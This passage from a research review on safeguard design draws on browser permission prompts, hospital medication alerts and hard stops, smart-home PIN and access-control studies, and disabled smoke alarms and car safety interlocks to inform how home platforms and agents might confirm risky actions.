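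Later versions of Android asked the first time an app needed a permission and then remembered the answer. But a person who lets a map app use her location while she is driving has not thought about whether it may do so at night. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), the same group studied 131 people and trained a program to predict their decisions from context and past behaviour. The program prompted them only when its prediction was uncertain. Its predictions were correct 96.8% of the time, with about a quarter as many errors as when the system asked only once.

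An error rate of 3.2% may be tolerable for an app's access to location, but on a front door that receives ten requests a day, it would mean a wrong decision about every three days. It then matters whether the mistakes keep the cleaner out or let a stranger in, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between the two.

### How Chrome quieted notification requests

Bilogrevic and colleagues (2021) reported in *Shhh...be quiet!* that websites' requests to send notifications made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome, yet users granted only 10% of these requests on desktop computers and 21% on Android. Most of these requests only interrupted users and gave them practice at dismissing permission prompts.

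In February 2020 Chrome introduced a quieter form of the notification permission request, which shows a small indicator instead of a box that users must answer. It appears for users who repeatedly refuse notifications and on sites whose requests most people refuse. Users who want a site's notifications can still open the indicator and allow them. In a test with more than 40 million users, the change reduced unwanted actions on the prompts by up to 30% and the rate of granting permission by less than 5%. In October 2025 Google announced that Chrome would also withdraw the permission from sites that send many notifications to users who ignore them.

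The method works because the site just sends no notifications if a request goes unanswered, which does no harm. A home platform could treat an appliance maker's request to send offers the same way, but not a request to unlock the door for the resident's father, who would have to wait outside until she noticed a small icon.

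## Hospital trials of tiered alerts and hard stops

Chrome could hide notification requests because nothing bad happens if a user misses one. In a hospital, a doctor who misses a warning about a dangerous prescription may harm a patient. Software that refuses the order may also cause harm, because some patients need a risky drug. In many hospitals, doctors order drugs on a computer that checks each order and shows an alert if, for example, the new drug interacts badly with one the patient already takes. The doctor then changes the order or goes ahead.

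These hospital alerts are probably more like an agent's prompts at home than any other prompts researchers have studied at length. They interrupt busy people many times a day, and a wrong answer can cause physical harm. The software logs the answers, and hospitals have tried both tiered alerts and hard blocks, called hard stops, with working doctors.

Hospital vocabulary can confuse readers used to confirmation prompts, because a doctor who "accepts" an alert follows its advice and gives up or changes the order. This is like someone at home declining a device's prompt to unlock the door. A doctor who "overrides" the alert goes ahead with the order.

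### How often doctors override alerts

Doctors override most alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues that put the override rate between 49% and 96%. In 34 studies from Asia, Europe, the United States and the United Kingdom, clinicians overrode between 55% and 98% of drug interaction alerts.

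*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs doctors ordered for inpatients. Staff overrode 95% of all alerts, and in 37.7% of cases they gave no reason.

Many overrides are correct, so an override rate, like a click-through rate, counts good decisions together with bad ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates in a group of primary care practices. Researchers judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

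Doctors have some sensible reasons to override alerts. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (Isaac, Weissman and colleagues, 2009) found that the odds of accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had taken the drug before. A doctor may reasonably expect a patient who has tolerated a combination for a year to keep tolerating it. A more worrying result from the same study, reported in Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009), is that clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept alerts about severe interactions than about milder ones.

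### Workload or repetition

Doctors might ignore alerts because they have too much to do, have seen the same alert too often, or because most alerts contain nothing useful. Ancker and colleagues tried to separate these causes using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York City. The records included about 1.27 million reminders, such as one to offer a flu vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts.

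The number of patients clinicians saw had no measurable effect on the share of alerts they accepted. But with each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given one. When the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year rose by five percentage points, acceptance fell by 10%.

About a quarter of reminders and almost a third of drug alerts were repeats. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode later repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time. Much of what looks like inattention may therefore be clinicians repeating a decision they had already made.

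Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation, which they call desensitization. They tracked six new reminders from the month each was introduced, expecting acceptance to start high and then fall. Only a flu vaccine reminder followed this pattern, and they suspect this was because patients late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

This is weak evidence against habituation, because six reminders are few and a typical clinician already received more than 4,000 a year. If habituation spreads between similar stimuli, as it seemed to in the browser experiments, these clinicians may have stopped noticing the format before the new reminders arrived. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Their own data also fit poorly with a simple theory of overload, because clinicians who received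 more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders. Ancker and colleagues suggest that patients who take many drugs might explain this.

Repeated alerts can lead staff to miss a new one. Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Half of CDS prescription alert overrides are inappropriate* describes a two-year-old boy whose record listed an allergy to a class of antibiotics. Hospital staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts to give him other medicines. When someone added a new drug allergy to his record, the staff missed its significance and continued to give him an inappropriate drug. His condition worsened, and he later died. According to the case report, desensitization was to blame, and the confusion contributed to his decline.

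### Tiering alerts by severity

If doctors ignore alerts because most are trivial, a hospital could interrupt doctors only for the serious ones. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) used 71,350 alerts from one year to compare two academic medical centers with the same drug interaction checking service. One center displayed alerts differently according to their severity and blocked the most dangerous combinations. The other did not tier its alerts.

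| Severity of the interaction | Alerts accepted with tiers | Alerts accepted without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderate | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |

Compliance was 100% with the hard stop because the software gave doctors no way to continue, so that figure doesn't measure attention. The 34% is more informative because doctors without a hard stop had a choice, and they went ahead with about two thirds of the most dangerous combinations. A hard stop would have blocked all of these, including any that were justified.

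The moderate alerts are a better test of tiering because doctors at both centers could override them. Doctors at the tiered hospital accepted nearly three times as many. This was probably because fewer alerts interrupted them and they were less fatigued, according to *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide on the same data. But Patient Safety Solutions notes that moderate alerts at the tiered hospital also required the doctor to take some action, which may have affected acceptance. Paterno and colleagues also did not randomly assign doctors to the two hospitals, so differences in staff or patients could explain part of the gap.

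Even with tiering, doctors overrode 71% of the moderate alerts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* is a more recent study of a specialty hospital with three tiers of alerts. The hospital's mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they concerned, its warnings 54.2%, and its reminders 1%. The hospital put the more serious errors in the higher tiers, so doctors may have responded to the seriousness of the error as well as to the force of the alert. Even so, more than 51,000 reminders had no effect on the prescription. If a home platform's lowest tier worked no better, letting those actions run without a message would make little difference.

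The top tier at Paterno's hospital made up only 0.2% of alerts, according to Patient Safety Solutions. A TechTarget article on a review of hard stops mentions a study in which staff accepted them well, probably because they were rare. A hospital that blocked every moderate interaction would presumably get more complaints and more attempts to get around the system.

### The trial of a nearly hard stop

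Paterno and colleagues counted accepted alerts but did not track patient outcomes. In a randomized trial at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals, Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues also looked for harm. They first published the trial in 2010, and Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe it in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*.

The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already telephoned doctors who prescribed the drugs together, but some doctors kept prescribing the combination. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training, to either the usual phone call or a new alert that refused the order.

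The alert's text prohibited the combination unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. In that case, the doctor could telephone the pharmacy or enter in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Strom's team called the alert a "nearly" hard stop because of this second option, which clinicians used for only seven alerts.

The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the group with the block, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the other group that would have triggered an alert.

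The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the difference. A pharmacist might have taken longer than ten minutes to call, and a doctor who changed her mind after the call would still have counted as a failure. Some of the failures in the group with the block may also have been proper decisions. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 78 of the 83 repeated orders in that group were for warfarin, and the alert had told doctors they could order warfarin if they stopped the antibiotic.

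Clinicians responded best to the block in the first three months and steadily less well after that, though the two groups still differed at the end. Frequent exposure is an unlikely explanation, because only 55 of the 985 clinicians in the group with the block triggered the alert, on average between three and four times each. Clinicians may have told each other how to deal with it.

The university's ethics board had first objected to the trial because it thought the block was certain to work, and that it would be wrong to withhold it from half of the doctors. The board gave its approval on condition that the researchers check every month for unintended effects. After six months it stopped the trial because of what those checks had found in four patients in the group with the block:

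- One patient got the antibiotic three days late.
- A critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic that should have protected against infection.
- Two patients got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

The alerts in that group concerned 52 patients, so the block delayed or prevented necessary treatment for about one in thirteen of them. The researchers' main measure could not have revealed these cases because it counted a block as a success if the doctor did not repeat the order within ten minutes, even when the patient needed the treatment.

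Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed patients. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, stated that none of the four patients was harmed, and Strom and Schinnar found no infection or clot in the records that the delays could have caused. Yet Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people". The records support Penn Medicine's account, but the board did not need evidence of harm before it acted.

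Nobody knows whether the block did more good than harm overall. Finding out would require counting the patients who bled because they received both drugs, which Strom and Schinnar acknowledge would take a further review of records. Evidence about patients' health is also incomplete in the wider field. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, concludes that almost all the alerts improved prescribing and that most studies of patients' health found a benefit. However, another review, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, describes the effect of interaction alerts on patients as unproven.

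A block can succeed where a prompt fails because it does not depend on anyone's attention, but for the same reason it also stops the rare justified order. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year receive both drugs, some of them for good reason, such as certain HIV patients. The trial provided two ways to obtain an exception, but four patients still went without treatment they needed. A home platform should therefore offer exceptions and also keep each refused request visible until someone deals with it.

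### How far the results apply at home

Doctors have years of training in the risks that the alerts describe. Two thirds of the overrides by the most frequent overriders were appropriate, partly because those clinicians had knowledge that the software lacked. A resident of a connected home can recognize her father's voice better than any agent can, but she may not know what happens if a valve stays shut overnight, so her overrides of technical warnings are likely to be worse than a doctor's.

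A resident might override fewer alerts. In the clinics Ancker studied, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts. The researchers suggest one possible reason is that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology and defer more to the software. But both groups accepted fewer than 1% of these alerts, so this is weak evidence that residents would be careful.

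Accountability probably matters more. A doctor's name is on the order, a pharmacist may call about it, and colleagues can read the reason she gave. Nobody reviews the answers of someone at home, who could type "x" every time a platform required a reason for unlocking the door. Doctors also cannot uninstall the hospital's software when they dislike an alert, while people at home can often switch off the feature or buy a different lock. Blocks at home may therefore lead more people to remove the safeguard altogether, an effect the hospital trials could not measure.

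The finding that people stop responding to repeated, uninformative alerts is more likely to apply to home devices than the percentages are, because it does not depend on medical training. A block may be more dangerous at home. Hospital staff are on duty all night and can phone a pharmacist, but they still took up to three days to correct a refused order. If a platform stops an agent from unlocking a door, as Google's does, or from turning up the heating in an empty house, there may be nobody there to notice that the refusal was a mistake.

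## Interviews and surveys about security settings in smart homes

Researchers have mostly studied security settings in smart homes by asking residents what they do or would do, because there is rarely a record of why someone turned off a PIN or gave the babysitter a code. The answers are weak evidence of behaviour, because many of the questions were about features the participants had never used.

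### Saying a PIN aloud

Most voice assistants have no keypad, so a platform that requires a PIN to unlock a door may ask the user to say it. For *Exploring Authentication for Security-Sensitive Tasks on Smart Home Voice Assistants*, Ponticello, Fassl and Krombholz (2021) interviewed 16 users of Amazon's Alexa in Germany, Austria and Italy. They showed each participant four illustrated scenarios: paying back a friend during a dinner party, paying a bill in front of the television, unlocking the front door, and checking a bank payment after gardening while children ran around. In the first three, the user spoke a four-digit code. The interviewers asked what problems might arise, and raised security themselves only if the participant had not.

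In the door scenario, someone comes home from shopping with her hands full, asks Alexa to unlock the door, and says her code when Alexa asks for it. This is the best case for a spoken PIN, because she would have to put the bags down to use a keypad or a phone. But she is standing outside, where she may not know who is listening. She could cover a keypad with her hand, whereas anyone who hears the four digits can repeat them until she changes the code.

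Participants worried most about being overheard, often by people they knew. One trusted their friends, "but not with my money". Some would share the code with a partner, while others feared what a partner might do after a bad separation. Another participant said that children "soak everything up like a sponge" and might use the code to transfer money or top up a phone. Participants mostly expected pranks from friends and children.

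If a household has only one entry code, residents have to share it with any guest who needs to get in, such as a babysitter, and can end that guest's access only by changing the code for everyone.

To guard against eavesdropping, participants suggested moving to another room, whispering, or changing the code regularly. Moving to another room doesn't help someone standing at the front door. Changing the code gives people another number to remember, and participants already expected to mix up or reuse codes. One participant was sure that people would use their debit card PIN for the front door, in which case a neighbour who overheard the door code would also know the card's PIN.

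Some participants still preferred a spoken code to nothing. It would stop a visiting friend from paying a bill as a joke and prevent accidental commands, since people don't recite PINs in ordinary conversation. Ponticello and colleagues cite work by Schönherr and colleagues, who found more than 1,000 phrases in television shows, news and audiobooks that accidentally woke voice assistants.

A spoken PIN gives some evidence of who is asking to unlock a door, but it doesn't show whether unlocking it is a good idea. For example, a resident who is fooled by a text message from someone posing as a courier will still say the correct PIN.

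### How people rate the spoken PIN

In *Authentication methods for voice services on smart speakers*, Renz, Neff and colleagues (2023) compared the spoken PIN with other ways of proving who is speaking. They first surveyed 696 people from 42 countries, 41% of whom owned a smart speaker, and explained five methods to them in cartoons. They then replaced one method, a bank card reader, with one in which the user's phone plays a melody that the speaker recognises. Eighteen people in Switzerland, recruited among the researchers' acquaintances, tried the resulting five methods on a Google speaker connected to a fake bank.

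Participants ranked the methods, and the researchers converted the ranks into scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Method | Security, survey | Security, laboratory | Ease of use, survey | Ease of use, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken PIN | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Voice recognition | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Pressing a button in a phone app | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Reading out a code from a phone app | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
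| Card reader | 3.4 | not tested | 1.9 | not tested |
| Melody played by the phone | not tested | 2.2 | not tested | 3.7 |

The survey respondents thought the spoken PIN was the easiest method and one of the less secure. Its score for ease was much lower in the laboratory, but part of that drop comes from the ranking method. When people rank five methods, the average scores always add up to 15. The melody scored 1.8 points more for ease than the card reader it replaced, so the other four methods had to lose 1.8 points between them. The PIN lost 0.9, about twice an equal share. The PIN may have been more trouble to use than it looked in the cartoon, though 18 people are too few to be confident of that.

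The melody tied for easiest to use and ranked last for security. It requires no action from the user, which several participants found unsettling. "I guess I only feel secure when I enter a code," one said. Renz and colleagues suggest that people associate security with doing something by hand. If so, a confirmation prompt can reassure residents just because they have to press a button, even after they have stopped reading it.

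The phone methods did better on security, but participants in both studies asked why they should talk to a speaker if they had to pick up a phone anyway. One of Ponticello's interviewees called it "defeating the point of the Alexa". Ponticello's interviewees liked the idea of voice recognition best, provided it became trustworthy. They doubted that current systems could recognize a user with a cold or tell a live voice from a recording, which fits voice recognition's low security scores in the table.

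Renz's participants were banking, with their hands free and no children in the room. Their rankings might change on a doorstep, where picking up a phone takes more effort and more strangers can overhear a PIN.

### Distrust, disuse and disabling

Most of Ponticello's participants said they would not use an authentication method they considered insecure, especially for a task they could do another way. Several would go back to a phone or computer, which they already trusted. One said that for these tasks the ratio of comfort to risk was "not profitable for me".

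Avoiding spoken PINs for this reason is not confirmation fatigue, because most of the interviewees had never used voice-based authentication and so were unlikely to be tired of it. Going back to a key does not override a safeguard either, since a command to unlock by voice would still require the PIN, whereas turning off the PIN and continuing to unlock the door by voice would. A platform that recorded fewer spoken PINs each month could not tell whether users had gone back to their keys or turned off the PIN unless it also counted the unlock commands that went through without a PIN.

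Fewer requests would help a resident who is tired of them, but not one who thinks the whole street can hear her code. She needs a method she has reason to trust. Some participants said they would test voice recognition by disguising their voices to see whether they could fool Alexa. Ponticello and colleagues recommend a practice mode that lets users try this as often as they like without being locked out.

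Awkward safeguards can also lead people to switch things off. Ponticello's team cite interviews by Chalhoub and Flechais in which smart speaker users found features such as muting hard to use, and responded by disabling features or disconnecting the speaker. Those interviews do not show how often people disable PINs for the same reason.

None of these studies measured how many users turn off a voice PIN, and that rate cannot be inferred from stated attitudes. Ponticello's team marked 37 passages in which participants talked about avoiding the system for security reasons, but several passages can come from the same person. Even a count of people would cover only 16 volunteers, who were discussing services that were mostly unavailable where they lived.

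To calculate a removal rate, a platform would have to count how many households with a PIN for unlocking doors by voice later remove it, excluding those that never set one up. Amazon's voice code for purchases was optional, for example, so an account without a code may never have had one. The rate would also depend on the platform's rules, since users cannot remove a PIN that the platform requires.

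### Rules that depend on the person and the action

He, Golla and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, found that people want much finer distinctions than a household PIN allows, since a PIN gives everyone who knows it the same power at any hour. The study surveyed 425 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Each respondent was asked about one of 22 actions, such as switching on a light or viewing a lock's log, and chose whether each of six people should be able to do it always, sometimes or never.

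On average across all the actions, 93.5% of respondents would always allow a spouse to perform them. Only 18.1% would always allow a visiting relative, 10.3% a babysitter, 8.3% an eight-year-old child and 0.7% a neighbour. The answers also varied between functions of the same device. On average across the six people, 32.5% of respondents would never let them play music through a voice assistant, but 59.7% would never let them order goods through it.

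Respondents often answered "sometimes" to questions about the front door. Two thirds would sometimes let a babysitter answer the doorbell through the system, because parents hire a babysitter for when they are out. A few would let a neighbour do so while they were on holiday. Only about 19 people answered for each action, so one person's answer can change a percentage by five points. Some respondents owned no such devices and were guessing what they would want.

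He and colleagues derived default rules from these answers. For instance, anyone at home may adjust the lights, and visitors may never use locks, doors or cameras. The second rule conflicts with what most respondents said about the babysitter and the doorbell. A parent blocked by this rule may well give the babysitter the household PIN, which she will still know next month. Personal access that expires at midnight would be safer. In 2018, the team found that a Kwikset lock could limit access by time, but an August lock offered only "owner" and "guest" access, and the Nest thermostat gave additional users either full control or none.

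An agent issues commands for whoever is talking to it, which adds a difficulty the survey did not cover. If respondents would let their spouse but not their eight-year-old order goods, the agent has to identify which of them is speaking, or the child will get the spouse's permissions.

### What people trade for convenience

*User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (Zheng, Apthorpe and colleagues, 2018) is relevant to the claim that residents put convenience ahead of security. It reports interviews with 11 people in eight American households, nearly all of which included someone with a background in technology. Participants most often gave convenience as their reason for buying connected devices. One knew that the devices had a reputation for being easy to hack, but said that the peace of mind they gave her outweighed the worry. Another had built his own home automation system to keep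 his data away from companies, but was still tempted by a Nest thermostat and said, "Sometimes I do just go with what's convenient."

Zeng, Mare and Roesner (2017) interviewed 15 people for *End User Security & Privacy Concerns with Smart Homes*, 12 who ran their smart home and three who lived in one that someone else ran. Seven described an explicit trade-off, accepting some security or privacy risk in return for what the devices could do. One had asked other people three or four times to write automations for his home, and did not worry about the code they sent him.

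In most of the examples, however, participants were trading away data. Zheng and colleagues asked about manufacturers, advertisers, internet providers and governments, and the participants Zeng's team quoted on this point were talking about Google's advertising and Amazon's recordings. Someone who lets Amazon keep her voice recordings may still care a great deal about who can open her door. Physical security was the most common concern in Zeng's interviews, shared by 11 of the 15 participants.

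Ponticello's interviewees also wanted stricter checks for riskier actions. Several wanted no code for looking at past payments, but most wanted some check before money moved, and they wanted stronger checks at the front door than in the living room. Similarly, programmers told Salerno's team that they look more closely at requests to write or delete. This pattern suggests that residents would accept some inconvenience when unlocking a door if the platform spared them that inconvenience when turning on a lamp.

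Users who prefer convenience may still misjudge the risk. One of Zeng's participants had read about attacks on smart light bulbs but thought nobody would pull up outside his house to try one because he lived in a small town. Zeng and colleagues point out that this reasoning overlooks untargeted attacks, which can hit devices anywhere. If he applied the same reasoning to an internet-connected lock, he would need better information about the risk to make an informed choice in favor of convenience.

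Both studies recruited people who had already bought connected devices. Anyone who found the risk unacceptable probably hadn't bought one, so these interviews probably overstate how willing people in general are to make the trade.

### Settings that people cannot find or check

A PIN may be off because the resident could not find the setting, or because she believes it is on. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment with other settings. In *Am I Just Dumb?*, van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026) gave 28 people in the Netherlands two pieces of government advice about connected devices: change the default password and check for updates. Each person tried to apply both to three devices from a set of six bestsellers that included a smart plug, an indoor camera and Amazon's Echo Dot speaker. Each of the 168 attempts had a limit of roughly ten minutes.

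The password advice concerns default passwords, which manufacturers set and anyone can look up online. The researchers could not find one on any of the six devices. They had warned participants that a setting might not apply, but no participant concluded that this one didn't. In 50 of the 84 password attempts, participants reached the password for their online account with the manufacturer. In 49 of those, they believed they had followed the advice, although it was about the device's password rather than the account's. In another 33 attempts, they found no password setting.

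Participants did better with updates, partly because the advice listed steps to follow. They found the update status of the device's own software in 38 of 84 attempts. In another 19, they found only an update for the phone app and mistook it for the device's update. Even on the correct screen, participants sometimes could not tell whether the device was up to date.

The Echo Dot was the hardest device for passwords. Participants found no password setting in 13 of 14 attempts, which took ten minutes on average. One asked the speaker to change its password and kept searching after it replied, "It doesn't support that". Across the study, half of the participants blamed themselves for their difficulties, although they had done about as well as the others. Another participant left the device's software alone for fear of breaking something.

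Participants demonstrated each change without saving it, so they never saw any message that saving would have triggered. This could explain some of their uncertainty, but not why they mistook an account password for a device password.

Smart locks can cause similar confusion. A resident might set a PIN for opening the lock's app and assume that voice commands now require it too. Someone who later inspected the settings would find voice unlocking unprotected and might conclude that the resident had chosen convenience over security, when she had tried to make the lock more secure. The same could happen with an oven timer or an alarm.

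Participants had fewer doubts when the device showed its status clearly. One who saw "0 available updates" said that even they could understand it. In six attempts, the device started updating by itself or reported that updates were automatic, and none of those participants were unsure of the result. A home platform could do the same for the lock with a sentence such as "Anyone who speaks to the kitchen speaker can unlock the front door." Van Harten and colleagues go further and recommend that manufacturers choose secure defaults, so that owners don't have to find the settings themselves.

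### When one resident removes another's protection

Suppose a man turns off the PIN for voice unlocking because he always comes home with his hands full. His wife works nights and relies on the PIN to stop their son's friends from letting themselves in. His choice is reasonable for him, but she now goes to work believing the PIN still protects the door. She may be worse off than if there had never been a PIN, because she would then have thought of some other precaution.

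The person who sets up a smart home usually has more control over it than the people who live with it. Zeng's team found tensions between them and warned that in extreme cases the person in charge could spy on the others or deny them access. Three of the 15 participants worried about another user in the home spying. Zeng and Roesner (2019) report in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* that the technology is often badly designed for several users and sometimes lacks even basic access control.

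In He's survey, 89.7% of respondents would always let a spouse add users, connect devices and install updates. Many explained that they trusted their spouse completely or that a marriage should be equal. Only 68.4% would always let a spouse delete the lock's log, and one respondent wrote that nobody should be able to. The wife could see from a permanent log who removed the PIN and when, but only if she thought to look, whereas a message to every adult in the home would reach her before her next shift.

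Such a message could be dangerous in a home with an abusive partner. An alert that tells the night worker her PIN is gone would also tell an abuser that his partner has just changed the code to keep him out. Zheng's team cite a *New York Times* report from June 2018 on abusers who used connected devices to watch and control the people they lived with. None of the team's own participants raised the subject, but the researchers did not ask about it and often interviewed members of a household together. They also note that people at risk are less likely to volunteer for such studies.

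## Physical safeguards that people switch off

The smart-home interviews could not show how many people remove a PIN, but researchers have figures for how often people disable older safeguards. They have checked smoke alarms in homes, recorded the settings of cars brought in for service, and asked safety inspectors about machine guards in factories. The alarm trials and car counts are the most reliable because someone looked at each device, while the factory figures are mostly estimates.

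### Smoke alarms without batteries

About 20% of American homes had smoke alarms but none that worked, according to a white paper by the Public/Private Fire Safety Council, a group of federal agencies and other organizations. In nearly all of these homes, the alarm batteries were dead or missing. Of the households that gave a reason, nearly half blamed nuisance alarms, which go off when there is no dangerous fire.

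Among smoke alarms that failed when needed in reported American fires, 46% had a missing or disconnected battery and another 24% had a dead one, according to the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA). NFPA names nuisance alarms as the main reason people disconnect smoke alarms. UL's *Smoke Alarm Messages for Fire Safety Professionals* (2024) identifies cooking as their usual cause. Some people whose alarms had no battery may not have meant to disable them, since a person can take out a flat battery and forget to replace it.

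Alarms wired into the mains are harder to disable. NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* reports that hardwired alarms operated in 94% of fires large enough to trigger them, compared with 81% for battery-powered alarms. Part of that gap must come from batteries that simply ran down.

Mueller, Sidman and colleagues compared two kinds of smoke alarm in 761 low- and middle-income households in King County, Washington (*Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality*, 2008). Ionization alarms detect smoke when it changes a small electric current, and photoelectric alarms detect it when it scatters light. Ionization alarms react more readily to the fine particles from frying and toasting, so they tend to give more false alarms near a kitchen.

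*Not all smoke alarms created equal* (Tormey, 2008) reports that 20% of the ionization alarms did not work after nine months, compared with 5% of the photoelectric ones. Checks six months later gave similar results. Because the researchers assigned the alarms at random, the type of alarm very likely caused the difference. Some batteries will have run down in both groups, but that would explain the fourfold gap only if one type used much more power.

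A trial in rural Iowa supports the explanation that nuisance alarms lead people to disable their smoke alarms. *Smoke Alarms by Type and Battery Life in Rural Households*, by Yang, Peek-Asa and colleagues, reports that 643 households received either ionization or photoelectric alarms. *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?* (2011) examined the alarms nearest the kitchen after 42 months. Ionization alarms were less likely to still work, partly because they had given more nuisance alarms. The study suggests using photoelectric alarms near the kitchen, although they cost more.

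Both trials measured whether alarms still worked, not how soon they would detect a fire. A type that frying smoke doesn't set off might also react later to some real fires, though a slower alarm is still better than one with no battery.

### The Nest alarm that people could silence by accident

Someone who takes out the battery to stop a false alarm also silences every later alarm. The Nest Protect, a connected smoke and carbon monoxide alarm from Nest Labs, offered an easier, temporary alternative. Users could silence some alerts by waving an arm near it. This feature was on by default.

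In May 2014, Nest recalled about 440,000 Nest Protect smoke and carbon monoxide alarms. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice, *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), warned that activity near the alarm during a fire could prevent it from sounding immediately. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nest Protect returns, without problematic hand-gesture control*, the alarm could mistake waving that was not directed at it for the signal to silence it. People trying to escape a fire or put it out may well wave their arms. Nest had received no reports of injuries or damage.

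The repair was a software update that turned the gesture off. It installed automatically on alarms that were online and linked to a Nest account, but owners of other alarms had to connect them first. Nest later put the alarm back on sale without the gesture.

A mute that ends by itself is a good way to handle smoke alarms set off by burnt toast. Nest's version failed because people also make the same signal for other reasons. A spoken command could fail in the same way if a television can trigger it. An agent that can mute a smoke alarm should therefore require a signal that people are unlikely to give by accident, and the mute should end after a few minutes.

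### The car that would not start

American drivers rarely wore seat belts around 1970. The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) cites a survey of cars from the 1968 to 1971 model years in which 9% to 16% of drivers wore only the lap belt and 1% to 6% also wore the shoulder belt. Education had not helped much, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) turned to technology.

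LSU Law's timeline of the rules shows that carmakers could fit either automatic seat belts or an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until people buckled up. They chose the interlock, and in 1974 Congress banned rules that required it.

NHTSA found higher belt use in cars from the 1974 and 1975 model years and credited the interlock, according to Automotive Fleet. But belt use across all cars was only about 20%, and by then people had disconnected many of the interlocks. Disconnecting an interlock affected only one car, while Congress's ban removed the requirement for everyone, including people who did not mind it.

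According to the National Academies, the 1974 law still prevented NHTSA in 2004 from requiring either the interlock or milder devices such as belt reminders. A home platform that imposes a very unpopular block might face a similar reaction, and its customers might then distrust its gentler safeguards too.

An earlier device, a buzzer with a warning light, significantly increased seat belt use in a study of rental cars but had no significant effect in a study of people's own cars. The National Academies attribute the difference partly to drivers being less likely to disable a device in a rental car. A week-long test of a smart lock could similarly overstate how many people will leave its safeguards on, because people will briefly tolerate an annoyance that they would disable if they had to live with it.

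In a later study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested an interlock on the gearshift. At first, it blocked all 16 drivers who said they always wore a seat belt, because they were used to putting the car into gear before buckling up.

About 80% of all participants found a gearshift interlock acceptable, while only 32% favoured one on the ignition, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. These are opinions after a brief trial, so they may not predict what owners would do after a year. The difference is still useful because both interlocks require the driver to buckle up and differ only in when they require it.

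### Lane warnings switched off at the button

IIHS has also counted how many drivers leave newer safety features on. Its researchers checked the settings of cars at dealerships, so the results do not depend on what drivers remember or admit. The cars kept their settings between trips, so a driver had to switch a feature off only once.

| Feature | Cars with the feature switched on |
|---|---|
| Lane warning or prevention, 2017 report | 51% |
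| Lane warning by vibration, 2017 report | 54% |
| Lane warning by sound, 2017 report | 46% |
| Lane warning or prevention, newer study | 87% |
| Visual speed warning, newer study | 70% |
| Audible speed warning, newer study | 14% |

The 2017 figures, from IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, cover 983 vehicles. Crash avoidance systems other than lane maintenance were on in at least 90% of the vehicles that had them, so drivers were not switching off safety technology in general. A lane warning can sound whenever a driver drifts over a line or changes lanes without signalling, but a front crash warning should be rare.

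Switching off lane warnings probably makes driving somewhat less safe. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* found that cars with lane warnings had 11% fewer of the crashes that such warnings are meant to prevent, a smaller benefit than in earlier studies. The researcher, Cicchino, estimated that the results would have matched the earlier ones if drivers had always kept the warnings on.

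The newer study, *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2025), covered cars from six manufacturers, model years 2017 to 2023. According to eDriving's *Drivers are aware of benefits of crash avoidance systems*, lane systems were on in 87% of the cars, and drivers were more likely to leave them on if the control was in a settings menu instead of on a button. Slightly more than half of the newer cars used a menu, compared with only one model in the earlier study.

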